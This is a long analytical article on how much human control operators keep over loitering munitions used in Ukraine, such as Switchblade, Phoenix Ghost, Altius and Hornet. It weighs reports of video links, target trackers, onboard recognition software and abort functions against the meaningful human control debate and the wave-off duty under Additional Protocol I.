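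### The units that preferred commercial drones

The operator's praise for the controls seems to conflict with reports from 2022 that some Ukrainian units preferred commercial drones carrying explosives because they were more "user-friendly". These reports go back to a CNN article that June, which attributed the claim to one source familiar with US intelligence and said this happened "in some cases". The source was an American describing Ukrainian units, not a soldier who had tried both kinds of drone. VoxUkraine's *MANIPULATION* (2022) compared the texts and showed that Russian media had turned CNN's claim into one that Ukrainian troops frequently refused Western weapons.

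Commercial drones may still have been easier for Ukrainian crews to use than the Switchblade. CNN described the Western systems as unfamiliar, and in June 2022 the crews had had Switchblades for only a few weeks, while many soldiers already knew how to fly a hobby quadcopter. The Armourer's Bench noted at the time that many commercial drones were dropping grenades. A drone of that kind can hover above a trench while its pilot looks, and the pilot can call off an attack without losing the drone.

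Haraluzhniy's interviewee was instead comparing the Switchblade with the FPV drone, which became common later. War on the Rocks describes FPV drones as unstable and unable to hover, fly slowly or linger over a target. According to the interviewee, an FPV pilot has no stabilization, no zoom and no second chance from the same angle. A unit could reasonably find the Switchblade harder to use than a grenade-dropping quadcopter but easier than an FPV drone.

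FPV drones are far cheaper, though, at $400 to $700 each. DroneXL cites a Ukrainian military analyst who calculated that attacking an infantryman with FPV drones costs about a seventh as much as using a Switchblade 300. Going by unit price alone, the gap would be more than a hundredfold, so the analyst presumably allowed for the many FPV drones that miss, or used a lower price for the Switchblade. The low price also makes restraint easier, because a pilot who crashes a $400 drone into a field to avoid a civilian loses little money.

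The interviewee did not think FPV drones had changed what Switchblades were for. There were far fewer Switchblades, and crews used FPV drones for the same precise tasks because they had nothing else. Switchblades were also unfairly distributed. Some units had to "claw and scrape" for a few shots, while others had so many that they fired them at ordinary infantrymen in trenches, which the interviewee called wasteful, stupid and unprofessional. A published SBU video from near Bakhmut in January 2023 shows one such strike. The pressure not to waste a launched munition therefore probably varied a great deal between units.

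### Complaints about damage

Much Ukrainian criticism of the Switchblade 300 is about how little damage it does. In October 2022 Major General Yuriy Danyk, an adviser to the head of the state arms company Ukroboronprom, called its effect on the battlefield "insignificant" because it couldn't destroy tanks and other heavy equipment. DefenseMirror's *U.S.-made Switchblade UAVs "Insignificant," Russian Orlan-type Drones Needed* (2022) reports that Danyk wanted Ukraine to build its own drones that could stay in the air for at least 24 hours. His role gave him some interest in that conclusion, but his point about the warhead is hardly controversial. The drone developer Yuriy Borovyk, who also complained of jamming, described a test in which a Switchblade strike cracked a bus window without shattering it.

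Neither complaint shows that the operator lacked control. If anything, a small blast makes a mistake less deadly for people nearby. Danyk also complained about a lack of "high-precision targeting", which would be relevant to control, but the translated remark seems to refer to the launchers and includes no example.

The anonymous operator, by contrast, estimated that 70 to 80 percent of munitions hit, and described flying into a window 8 kilometers away with that probability. But the estimate counts only munitions that take off successfully and find their target. If one in five failed before that point, the overall rate would be 56 to 64 percent. A hit may also fail to damage the target. In May 2023 a Ukrainian unit attacked an Osa air-defense vehicle with a Switchblade 300, and the video shows the munition working normally, according to a caption in Haraluzhniy's article. The Russians claimed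 that a net had protected the vehicle. Both accounts could be true, in which case the operator had full control but the net prevented damage.

The operator rated the weapon as highly effective overall, provided that crews use it within its capabilities. Suitable targets are valuable, poorly protected and either stationary or in a known place, such as surveillance posts, electronic warfare stations and command staff. Vehicles are also suitable if they aren't moving fast. DroneXL's 2025 list of users and targets is similar enough that it may derive from this interview, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

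Charlie Dean, a vice president at AeroVironment, hinted that the number of Switchblades in Ukrainian hands was steadily increasing, a claim Kyiv Post repeated in June 2024. The anonymous operator had spoken of a shortage in 2023. Both could be right, since Dean was talking about both models and the operator about only one, as seen from a few units, but Dean, unlike the operator, was selling the drones. A company's claim that soldiers use its drone is also weak evidence of its quality. Acuna, an industry source quoted by the Kyiv Independent, says that Ukraine has no standard test for drones and that everything depends on which brigade a company talks to.

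### Finding the target with another drone

If the 300's camera is too poor for searching, someone else has to find the target. The operator described a mission that begins with reconnaissance, then a second round to confirm the first, and then a plan that allows for failures. The crew usually fires two munitions. If each has a 70 to 80 percent chance of hitting and the outcomes are independent, at least one will hit 91 to 96 percent of the time. Having a second munition also makes it easier to abandon a bad approach with the first.

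The crew of a separate reconnaissance drone can watch a vehicle for half an hour, see who gets in and out, and follow it if it moves. The munition's operator then only has to confirm that the vehicle on the screen is the same one. Four minutes is plenty for that if the munition arrives in the right place. During the approach, the reconnaissance crew can also watch the surrounding roads, which the operator can't do while zoomed in on the vehicle. A spoken warning takes a few seconds to arrive, so it will help more before the dive than during it.

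As in a handoff between two operators, though, the person who gives the final order may know less about the target than the people who identified it. If the reconnaissance crew has mistaken a village's fuel truck for a Russian one, the munition's operator may correctly confirm that it is the truck the crew reported. The operator's look at the target is a second check only if it is good enough to reveal the mistake and the operator feels free to disagree. The anonymous operator also said that the most suitable targets are often ones that will move and never turn up again, so the crew may feel it has to strike now even when the battery would allow another lap.

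AeroVironment designed the 300 to work with the company's own reconnaissance drones, and the 2022 datasheet lists a kit that transfers a target's coordinates from them and shows both video feeds on one screen. The company says this reduces the operator's "cognitive load". It is unclear whether Ukraine received the kit, and the datasheet doesn't mention Ukrainian drones. AeroVironment advertises that crews can find and strike targets with the 600 without outside reconnaissance, but Ukrainian crews had such reconnaissance in most of the strikes their units have publicized.

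### The Buk strike

The best-known example is the attack on a Russian Buk air-defense launcher. On June 11, 2024, the Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive posted a video and announced that the Special Operations Forces had destroyed the launcher with a Switchblade. The strike may have happened earlier. According to Militarnyi's *Switchblade Long-Range Loitering Munition Destroys Russian Buk SAM*, the truck carrying the launcher had stopped in the village of Sarabash, in Donetsk region. A Ukrainian Shark reconnaissance drone was monitoring the launcher and helping to direct the attack.

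The weapon was very probably a Switchblade 600, but nobody has confirmed the model. Militarnyi wrote that it was "presumably" a 600 or an improved version. The distance supports this. The village was more than 30 kilometers from the front line, and the crew must have launched from the Ukrainian side, so the munition flew farther than the 30 kilometers AeroVironment now advertises for the 300 with its largest antenna. Kyiv Post could not verify the video's date or place, and found it difficult to tell from the footage alone which type of drone hit the launcher.

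Similarly, the account of a Shark drone acting as spotter has only one source, the charity's post. Kyiv Post and Militarnyi both relied on it, and Kyiv Post took the location from Militarnyi. Kyiv Post says the Special Operations Forces flew the Shark, while Militarnyi refers to separate aerial reconnaissance forces. The account is still credible, because the charity was in a position to know and a second drone would explain the video of the impact, which the munition's own camera couldn't have filmed from outside.

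If the crew launched from 5 kilometers behind the front, the munition flew 35 kilometers, which takes 19 minutes at cruising speed and would leave about 21 minutes of battery. The Shark could follow the launcher throughout the flight, so the operator would have little need to search when the munition arrived. Without a second drone, the crew would have been sending an expensive munition to where the launcher had been 19 minutes earlier.

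A Buk launcher is also easy to recognize, so identifying it was probably simple. It would have been harder to tell who else was nearby, because the truck had stopped in a village. Neither outlet mentions residents or reports whether the operator or the Shark's crew checked for them.

### Other strikes with the 600

In October 2024 a reconnaissance drone from Ukraine's 14th Separate Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Regiment found and tracked a Russian Tor air-defense vehicle. The regiment passed the coordinates to an SBU unit with Switchblade 600s, which hit the vehicle as it was starting to leave, according to Kyiv Post. Kulakova's *Ukrainian Forces Strike Russian "Tor" Air Defense System with Switchblade 600 Drone* gives the same order of events but credits the regiment's own operators with the strike. If Kyiv Post is right, the people who identified the Tor and those who attacked it belonged to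 different organizations.

In another strike, the same regiment found and targeted the crew of a Russian Supercam reconnaissance drone, who were trying to leave their position. Militarnyi's *Switchblade 600 drone hits Russian UAV crew* reports that the Ukrainians tracked the men's likely movements to adjust the munition's route. Besides saving search time, the second drone helped the regiment keep track of whom it was targeting. A group on foot can split up or mix with other people while the munition is on its way, and only continuous observation can establish that the men on the operator's screen are still the ones first identified.

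The pairing seems to have been routine by April 2025. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian FPV Drones Hit Buk Launcher and Radar* describes Switchblade 600s working in tandem with Sharks that month, and says the weapon's distinctive display makes it easy to recognize in videos. That removes some of the doubt about which model was used in the 2024 strike.

There is much less testimony about operating the 600 than the 300. Reports of these strikes come mostly from the units' own posts, which celebrate hits, and no 600 operator seems to have given an interview like Haraluzhniy's. In a statement quoted in Litnarovych's *Ukrainian Switchblade 600 Drones Wipe Out At Least $50 Million*, the regiment described its weapons as drones with "a target acquisition system and automatic guidance". That fits a tracker following a vehicle that an operator has marked, but it does not show how long the operator looked before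 marking the vehicle, or whether anyone was still watching when the drone hit.

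## Attacks that can be finished without a link

Under control by prior choice, a person picks the target or the place before or during the flight, and the munition then completes the attack unsupervised, without needing a data link. A Javelin gunner has only this kind of control. A Switchblade operator can be left with it if the link fails after the operator commits to the attack, because the target tracker keeps working without it. According to Janes, Ukraine has deliberately adopted this method for some of its own drones to make them harder to jam.

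An operator can target either a place or an object. For a place, such as a fuel depot, the operator enters the coordinates, and the munition explodes at that point regardless of what is there. An object has to be seen first. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how pilots do this with VGI-9, a guidance kit for FPV drones. The pilot flies to the area by hand, finds a target using an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen, and switches on the lock. The drone then makes its final descent without further input, although the pilot can still adjust its course slightly if the link holds.

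Software chooses the target when people set only an area and perhaps the kinds of object to attack. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone whose software chose what to hit, using a map people had drawn to limit where it could attack.

If a Russian fuel truck leaves the yard where a reconnaissance crew found it and a farmer parks a similar truck in the same spot, a munition sent to those coordinates hits the farmer's truck. A munition already tracking the Russian truck follows it, and one searching the area for trucks may attack either.

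Having a person choose the target or place in advance is therefore not always safer than letting software choose. If only the farmer's children were in the yard, good recognition software might find no truck and hold off, while a munition flying to coordinates would explode anyway. But a person who chooses in advance has at least judged a particular target or place, and an investigator can later ask them why they chose it.

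### Phoenix Ghost

Aevex advertises that its munitions can navigate without GPS by recognizing landmarks, and that they can "complete missions without direct intervention". According to TWZ's *Secretive Phoenix Ghost Kamikaze Drones Rushed To Ukraine*, radio links, daylight cameras and infrared cameras are optional and give the operator "some degree of direct control". Navigating by landmarks presumably requires a camera too, but software can recognize landmarks in the images without transmitting them to anyone.

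What an operator can do therefore depends on what the buyer ordered.

| Configuration | What a person chooses | What the operator can do after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed route, no radio link | The place and the route | Nothing |
| Radio link, no live picture | The place and the route | Perhaps change the destination or cancel, without seeing the target |
| Radio link and live picture | The place, and perhaps an object seen in flight | Look at the target, and perhaps redirect or cancel while the link holds |
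| Target recognition, no radio link | The area, and perhaps the kinds of target | Nothing |

The abilities in the table are inferred from the equipment. It is unclear which commands the munitions accept, and the descriptions TWZ quotes don't mention a command to call off an attack. An operator with a camera and a radio may be able to watch an attack but not stop it.

The first Phoenix Ghosts in Ukraine were Daggers. *The Mysterious Phoenix Ghost Drones Of The Ukraine War* (Bogaisky, 2024) reports that the initial contract was for 121 of them within three months, and that their bodies were cardboard mailing tubes wrapped in carbon fiber. Aevex also armed hundreds of drones that the US military had kept in warehouses for target practice. Demand for Dagger ended as the front settled into trench warfare and Ukraine began mass-producing its own small attack drones, and Aevex turned to the larger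 Disruptor and Dominator.

According to TWZ's *Warheads In Phoenix Ghost Kamikaze Drones Blast Straight Down*, Ukraine has clearly used Dagger and Disruptor, and appears to be using Dominator as well. Dominator's use is uncertain because wreckage found in Russia could have come from a locally made copy. Nobody has confirmed that Ukraine received Atlas, the small type that most resembles a Switchblade.

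Bogaisky, who visited the Aevex factory, writes that Disruptor and Dominator fly pre-programmed routes and can strike only stationary targets. If so, a person chooses a place before launch and the munition completes the attack on its own. This seems to conflict with Aevex's advertising, which describes munitions that "automatically detect, identify, locate, report" and attack threats. Most likely, the advertising covers everything a buyer could order, while Ukraine received a simpler version for about $69,000. But TWZ could not establish how the drones sent to Ukraine were configured, what triggers detonation or whether they can hit moving targets.

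If Bogaisky is right, the decision to attack can come hours before the explosion. Disruptor's published range and endurance imply a speed of about 130 kilometers an hour, so a flight to an ammunition depot 300 kilometers away takes about two and a quarter hours. The depot won't move in that time, but a passenger train might stop beside it. A Switchblade operator whose link fails during a nine-second dive has seen the target within seconds of impact.

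Long flights make some targets much less suitable than others. Aevex's drones can carry a fragmentation warhead that explodes overhead, and Bogaisky mentions troops at staging areas as a possible target. Soldiers may leave a staging area within two hours, and other people may arrive. A unit could keep a reconnaissance drone overhead until the munition arrived, but without a radio link to the munition it could not stop the attack if the wrong people turned up.

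### Altius

The British government describes Altius as a drone that monitors an area before striking targets that enter it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Britain procures US-made Altius drones with 440km range for Ukraine*. This description could fit an operator who watches a road by video and picks a truck, or software that waits for a truck to appear. With a working link and live video, an operator could choose and confirm a target late in the flight. Without a link, the Altius-600M could finish an attack only if it already had a target or its software could choose one. It is unclear whether the versions in Ukraine could attack in either way.

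The reports of poor performance may mean that the drones the SBU gave up on were not good at finishing attacks alone, since losing communication should otherwise have mattered less. But the reports don't rule out a capable tracker, because a link that fails during the search leaves the munition without a target to track. Militarnyi attributes the SBU's decision to Russian electronic warfare in general, which would also include GPS jamming.

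Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites two sources who said that Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023. It also reports that in the US Air Force tests of November 2025, one Altius nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground and another spiraled to earth. The first test was meant to show whether the drone could fly and conduct surveillance, so it provides evidence about reliability but little about who or what controls an attack.

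Anduril's spokesperson called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not give the results. In a longer published reply, quoted by Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company admitted that "we do fail … a lot" and defended this as part of rapid development. It said that in one trial Altius flew successfully two days after engineers found and fixed a software fault that had made the launch tube recoil dangerously.

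In its reply, Anduril concedes that Altius and its Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled early in the war under jamming that left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 percent. That figure describes drones in general, and the company gives none for Altius. Still, the concession makes the SBU's complaint more believable, because Anduril has good reason to avoid confirming it.

More recent testimony is more favorable, but there is little of it. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to supply Ukraine with more Altius drones, both the 600M and the larger 700M, for use in the Black Sea. That November the British defense ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had received the drones and was satisfied with them. The ministry is not a neutral source, because it bought the drones, and the Ukrainian military declined to comment. The navy and the SBU could both be right if the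 later drones were better, or if there was less jamming over the sea than over the front.

Anduril has since demonstrated more autonomy in the United States. Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm* (2026), citing the company's account, reports that in August 2026 a Black Hawk launched a group of Altius-700 drones that found targets, shared data and attacked on their own. It is unclear whether anyone on the helicopter approved the individual targets. The demonstration used the 700 rather than the 600M, so it isn't evidence of what software the Ukrainian Navy's drones carry.

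### Target recognition in the newer Switchblades

In its October 2025 announcement of new Switchblades, AeroVironment advertised the Switchblade 400, an anti-tank model that one soldier can carry, as providing "autonomous detection, classification, and elimination of threats". It also promised that the 400, the 600 Block 2 and the latest 300 Block 20 would all have the wave-off and recommit functions.

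The two promises are compatible, but together they don't establish whether the operator or the software orders the attack. A wave-off would work equally well in either case. Automatic target recognition might outline several vehicles on the screen and leave the operator to tap one and order the attack. "Elimination" would then refer only to the dive, which older Switchblades also fly by themselves once committed.

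Alternatively, the software might pick a vehicle and commit to the attack, leaving the operator only the chance to stop it. An operator who was unsure whether a truck was Russian could then not protect the people in it by doing nothing, because the attack would no longer need the operator's order. If the link failed, the operator would also lose the ability to wave off the attack, and no person would have chosen the truck as a target.

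The cautious reading seems more likely. "Recommit" is a natural name for an order that an operator gives again, and AeroVironment advertises a "tap-to-target" screen for the 300 Block 20. The company says the vision software behind all three models detects, classifies, locates and tracks people, vehicles and ships, but doesn't mention attacking them. A Switchblade that chose and attacked targets by itself would also generally need the Pentagon's senior review for autonomous weapons. Companies also like to make their drones sound autonomous when selling them, but one sentence of advertising isn't enough to establish how the software works.

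AeroVironment does not say whether a buyer can switch off any autonomous attack mode, or whether every buyer receives it. It also does not say whether the software behaves differently if it has outlined a truck but loses the link before the operator commits to the attack. Software that can recognize a person cannot necessarily tell whether that person is a combatant, let alone whether a combatant is surrendering.

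It is unclear whether any of the new models has reached Ukraine. AeroVironment says "frontline Ukrainian warfighters" use Switchblade, but does not mention delivering the 400, the 600 Block 2 or the 300 with its new armor-piercing warhead. The company had raised production of the 600 from 40 to 240 a month over the previous year, but did not break that figure down by version or customer. The Switchblade 600 strikes reported in 2024 and early 2025 must have involved older versions, since they predate the announcement.

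### Hornet

Ukraine already uses another American loitering munition with target recognition, and on a far larger scale. Hornet is made by Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and costs roughly $5,000 to $6,000. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defense source who said Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. By comparison, Aevex had delivered about 5,000 drones to Ukraine by the end of 2024. Ukraine had had Hornets for only a few months when the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* in June 2025.

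Hornet's designers seem to have planned for long stretches without a link. According to Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets*, Hornet crosses the front by comparing the ground below with stored maps. It transmits only once it is far behind Russian lines, where the operator can again see its pictures as it hunts for trucks along the roads. Unlike Switchblade, which depends on its link throughout the flight to receive the operator's choices, Hornet can fly without one until the operator has a choice to make.

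Accounts differ on whether the operator or the software chooses Hornet's target. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, writes that software labels the objects it detects and that the operator "independently decides which target to engage". In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 report reprinted by Modern Ghana, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that Hornet can select a truck or an armored vehicle by itself, even without a connection to the pilot, but that the exact role of AI is unclear. France 24's journalists got no comment from the company on how the drone is piloted and no answer from the Ukrainian army.

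A source close to Perennial Autonomy told Janes (2026) that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement, and that operators of its Bumblebee quadcopter, a sister product of Hornet, choose from targets the software has identified. If the same policy applies to Hornet, Shumlianskyi's account describes its normal use. Barros could still be right about what the software can do when the link is down. Published videos can't settle the matter, because a red square around a truck looks the same whether a person or the software put it there.

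Shumlianskyi, relying largely on Russian studies of wreckage, reports that Hornets have sometimes changed target and attacked infantry. Either operators made those changes, which would mean people kept control until late in the flight, or the software made them, which would mean it selected human targets. He also reports misses in which the automatic lock failed to account for small obstacles. Hornet usually locks on from 300 to 500 meters away. At its top diving speed of 200 kilometers an hour, it covers that distance in five to nine seconds. It is unclear whether an operator can call off the attack in that time.

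### The case for automating the final attack

The case for letting munitions guide themselves for the last part of the flight is that onboard guidance hits more often and needs no radio link. Links fail, especially close to the target, and a failed link wastes a weapon that was about to hit something.

CSIS reports that Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which can cut an operator's link within a radius of 200 to 300 meters. A Switchblade 300 diving at 160 kilometers an hour would enter a 300-meter zone about 6.8 seconds before impact. Its operator would lose a little under three seconds of the time in which a wave-off is still possible, whereas a pilot flying an FPV drone by hand would be unable to steer for the whole final approach. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with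 Ukrainian drones.

Engineers can also build better links. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer describes fitting Starlink satellite terminals to fixed-wing attack drones. CSIS found more than 500 Vector reconnaissance drones in Ukraine using technology from Silvus to change frequency automatically when one is jammed. Silvus also makes the new radios in the Switchblade 600 Block 2. Better radios cost more and can still fail, but unlike onboard guidance, they let the operator change their mind. A drone can have both, as Hornet does.

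The claim about waste is strongest for FPV drones. According to CSIS, crews with onboard guidance often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. If a $500 drone hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. If adding a $100 module raises the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit costs $800. The crew also faces less danger because it launches fewer drones.

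This calculation leaves out the harm done by hitting the wrong target. A munition that breaks off its attack when it loses its link is wasted, but one that continues and kills a bystander may be recorded as a success. The saving also depends on when the link fails. If it fails after the operator commits to the attack, a Switchblade's tracker can probably already finish it, so further automation would save few of those munitions. If the link fails during the search, only software that chooses its own targets could save the attack, which goes beyond finishing what an operator started.

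The evidence on hit rates comes mainly from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. CSIS bases these figures on interviews and writes that several people from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed they were correct. It cites no trial, count of flights or definition of success, and some of the companies sell the guidance systems. Agreement across organizations is some evidence for the figures, but the interviewees may all have been repeating a number already in circulation.

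The improvement also depends on the pilot. CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled FPV pilots at 30 to 50 percent without onboard guidance. A rise to 70 or 80 percent would multiply their hits by 1.4 to 2.7, less than CSIS's headline figure of a three- to fourfold improvement. Average pilots, who are far more numerous, would gain more. CSIS adds that training on the automated functions usually takes less than a day, so an army short of skilled pilots has good reason to adopt these functions.

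Switchblade would probably gain much less, because it already has a tracker. The anonymous Ukrainian operator estimated the 300's hit rate at 70 to 80 percent, the same range CSIS gives for FPV drones with onboard guidance. Both figures are estimates from interviews and may count different things, but they suggest that Switchblade already had most of this improvement by the time Ukraine received it.

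Evidence from Hornet is more recent but no more rigorous. Ukrainian commanders told the journalist Serhii Okunev that its arrival had made successful strikes ten times as frequent in some areas. That could happen without a higher hit rate if crews launched many more drones or reached roads that had been out of range. A Russian Telegram channel credits Hornet with a success rate above 80 percent. Russians have little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's success, but they cannot easily count the drones that crashed unseen.

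A hit also need not be precise. The CSIS interviewees expected drones with onboard guidance to strike within a "reasonable radius", meaning somewhere on a tank or trench rather than at its weakest point. That may be good enough against a tank in a field, but when the target is beside an occupied house, an error of a meter or two could determine who is hurt, and the operator could not correct the aim.

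CSIS defines last-mile navigation, the technology behind the higher hit rate, as guidance that takes over once "the operator has confirmed the target". Its figures therefore measure how well a drone reaches a target that a person has already chosen. Even if they are all correct, they support only the claim that the operator controls the attack by choosing the target beforehand.

Anyone who wants software to choose the target needs to show that it would choose at least as well as an operator under the same conditions. This is plausible for the older Switchblade 300, which has a poor camera, because software might well recognize a tank in a grainy picture before a tired soldier did. CSIS argues in its summary that AI counters decoys and camouflage, but elsewhere lists inflatable tanks among the things that confuse both algorithms and people. It also describes ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition kit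 that can identify infantry, tanks, civilian cars, minivans and trucks and strike with a precision of about 90 centimeters, but gives no figure for how often the kit mistakes one for another.

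## Whether a live video link is meaningful human control

Switchblade's maker and American officials say the live video keeps a person in charge of each strike. Critics answer that an operator can watch a screen and approve an attack while still controlling very little. They disagree about whether the video link provides meaningful human control, the standard that people must have real and informed control over each use of force.

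The case for the video link has four premises:

1. The operator sees the target.
2. The operator understands the situation around it.
3. The operator has time to decide.
4. The operator can stop the attack.

If an attack meets all four conditions, it is hard to deny that the operator controlled it. But the video link alone cannot meet all four. The operator needs the link to see the target and to stop the attack, but even a perfect picture may not show whose truck is on the screen, and the link does not extend the munition's battery life.

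### The case for each premise

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) collects what makers and officials have said about these weapons. AeroVironment says that a person has to arm the Switchblade 600, and that this step "provides positive target confirmation". John Kirby, the Pentagon's press secretary in 2022, said Phoenix Ghost could "give you a sight picture of what it's seeing". A picture taken seconds before a strike is better evidence than a ten-minute-old radio report. But arming the weapon shows only that somebody approved the target. Whether they were right to approve it depends on what the camera showed, and a Ukrainian operator found the picture from the Switchblade 300 too poor to search with.

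On whether the operator understands the target, Steve Gitlin, then AeroVironment's chief marketing officer, described an operator who first "identifies the threat, be it a sniper or somebody laying wait in ambush", and only then designates it. Software flies the aircraft, which leaves the operator free to think. An American special forces soldier called such munitions "a good option for urban warfare" because they are precise and avoid collateral damage. But precision only determines where the warhead lands. The operator must still work out whether the person there is a sniper, and in Gitlin's example has already done so.

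In an influential study of loitering munitions, Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel noted that loitering gives soldiers longer to "decide when and what to strike". This is an advantage over a missile that arrives within seconds, but a smaller one than the advertised flight time suggests, because a basic Switchblade 300 that flies to its full range has only about four minutes of flight left. Loitering also doesn't give the operator more time during the dive, when there are only seconds to react to a surprise.

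The operator of a Switchblade 300 can abort an attack during the search, but not in the last four seconds of the dive or when the link is down. AeroVironment nevertheless says operators can "abort the mission at any time". Elbit Systems, an Israeli company, is more exact about its SkyStriker munition, saying the operator can abort up to two seconds before impact. Still, the American record in Afghanistan suggests that operators do abort attacks to spare civilians.

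Control depends most on what the operator knows about the target. If the operator knows that a tank is alone in a field, they have a good deal of control over the attack even if the link then fails. An operator who has mistaken a farmer's truck for a Russian one has no reason to use the wave-off, even with a perfect link. The link gives the operator a chance to notice the mistake, but much of the knowledge needed to identify a target has to come from reconnaissance, training and familiarity with the area.

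### A survey of 24 loitering munitions

The most detailed criticism is in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), by Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London. They argue that automation can make human control "more nominal than meaningful" even when a person still formally approves every strike.

The catalogue covers 24 munitions made by companies in ten countries. It records which parts of flight and targeting the software handles in each one and what the operator is supposed to do. Its compilers drew on brochures, official documents, news reports and social media. They also studied how armies had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

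The makers of most of the 24 munitions advertise that a human is in the loop, and most of the munitions reportedly have an abort function. But at least eight seem to have software that recognizes targets or other objects. Bode and Watts worry about what happens when such software suggests a target to a tired soldier under fire. People tend to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, and a soldier who must decide quickly has little chance to resist this automation bias. The soldier still presses the button, so a human is still in the loop, but the software has in effect chosen the target.

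Their main example of this danger is the Patriot, an American air defense system that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison with Switchblade is imperfect because a Patriot crew sees symbols that software has already classified and may have only seconds to respond, whereas the operator of an older Switchblade has to find the target by eye on video. It fits the newest Switchblades better, because their software can pick out vehicles and people.

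The study acknowledges that its method is limited because companies and governments publish little about how these weapons work. The term "autonomy" is also flexible, and companies may emphasize it to buyers and downplay it to regulators. The Turkish company STM, for example, advertised an autonomous mode for its Kargu-2 munition. After a UN panel suggested in 2021 that the Kargu-2 had attacked people in Libya without supervision, STM said that operators fully performed every strike.

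The last and most important limit is that a brochure may show what a munition can do but not how soldiers use it. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the British Parliament in April 2023, Watts acknowledges that researchers generally cannot use public sources to verify an operator's role in authorizing a strike. The survey is therefore better evidence that human control over these weapons is uncertain than that it is weak.

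Bode and Watts are researchers who also advocate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and they worked with Article 36, a British organization that campaigns for one. This is a reason to check how they interpret their sources, and their detailed citations make that easy.

### Their evidence on Switchblade and Phoenix Ghost

Bode and Watts count both Switchblades among the eight munitions with recognition software, but their evidence for the 300 is thin. They cite a datasheet in which AeroVironment promises the operator live video and GPS coordinates for "information gathering, targeting, or feature/object recognition". They read the last phrase as a reference to software, but it could equally mean that the operator uses the video to recognize things. They also cite a Janes reference book that mentions image processing, which might only refer to the software that tracks a target after the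 operator has marked it.

Bode and Watts make a stronger case about the direction of development. In a June 2023 article for the International Committee of the Red Cross, they note that AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, had said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". A company can have such technology without installing it, so the remark doesn't show that any Switchblade in Ukraine chose its own target. But it suggests that the operator's role depends partly on software settings and policy, which could change without any visible change to the weapon.

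Watts and Bode's catalogue entry for Phoenix Ghost has even less information about control. They wrote that no data were available on autonomous attack. They thought a human might be in the loop, based on Kirby's remark and reports of an infrared camera. That was a reasonable guess in April 2023, but it looks weaker now that Bogaisky has reported that Disruptor and Dominator fly pre-programmed routes.

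Bode and Watts state that operators in Ukraine have control only if they can watch the video and know enough about the situation to make an informed decision. Bode and Watts add that crews close to the front may be under too much pressure to question what the software suggests. This is plausible, though a crew that has held the same stretch of front for months may also know which houses are empty and which roads civilians still use.

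### How a defender could reply

Bode and Watts concede in a footnote that these problems also affect other weapons, both crewed and uncrewed. A pilot can misread a screen, and an artillery observer can be short of time. A defender of Switchblade could therefore argue that the objections apply to much of modern warfare and that singling out the video link is unfair. The problems are still just as serious, but critics need to show that Switchblade makes them worse.

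Critics of Switchblade point to range and flight time. They argue that a munition that can fly farther and longer could strike in more places, which makes the use of force less predictable. They quote Article 36's principle that human control shrinks as the area and duration of a weapon's "independent operation" grow. The word "independent" weakens their case. A Harpy operates independently over a large area when it hunts for radars by itself for hours, but a Switchblade circling for ten minutes while its operator decides does not, as long as the link works. After the operator commits, the Switchblade operates independently only for the few seconds of its dive.

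The two sides also partly agree. The first recommendation in the 2023 report is that states should "affirm, retain, and strengthen" the current practice of having a person assess each target directly and in real time. Bode and Watts therefore think a live view of the target is worth keeping but is not enough. They also want governments to publish how they train operators and to consider munitions that deactivate or destroy themselves when they lose contact.

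### The duty to stop an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". They must also do so if the target has special protection, as a hospital does, or if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

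Ukraine and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to cancel or suspend as customary law, which would bind the United States as well.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an operator to wave off a strike if the target turns out to be civilian, such as a fuel truck that belongs to a village. The operator does not have to wave off every time a civilian appears near a military target. If a truck is carrying shells to a Russian battery and a farmer walks past, the attack may still be lawful, because one likely civilian death is not always excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

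The wave-off makes the duty easier to meet because it lets the operator call off a strike after learning of a reason to stop. The treaty's word "suspend" also fits Switchblade well because the operator can resume the attack later.

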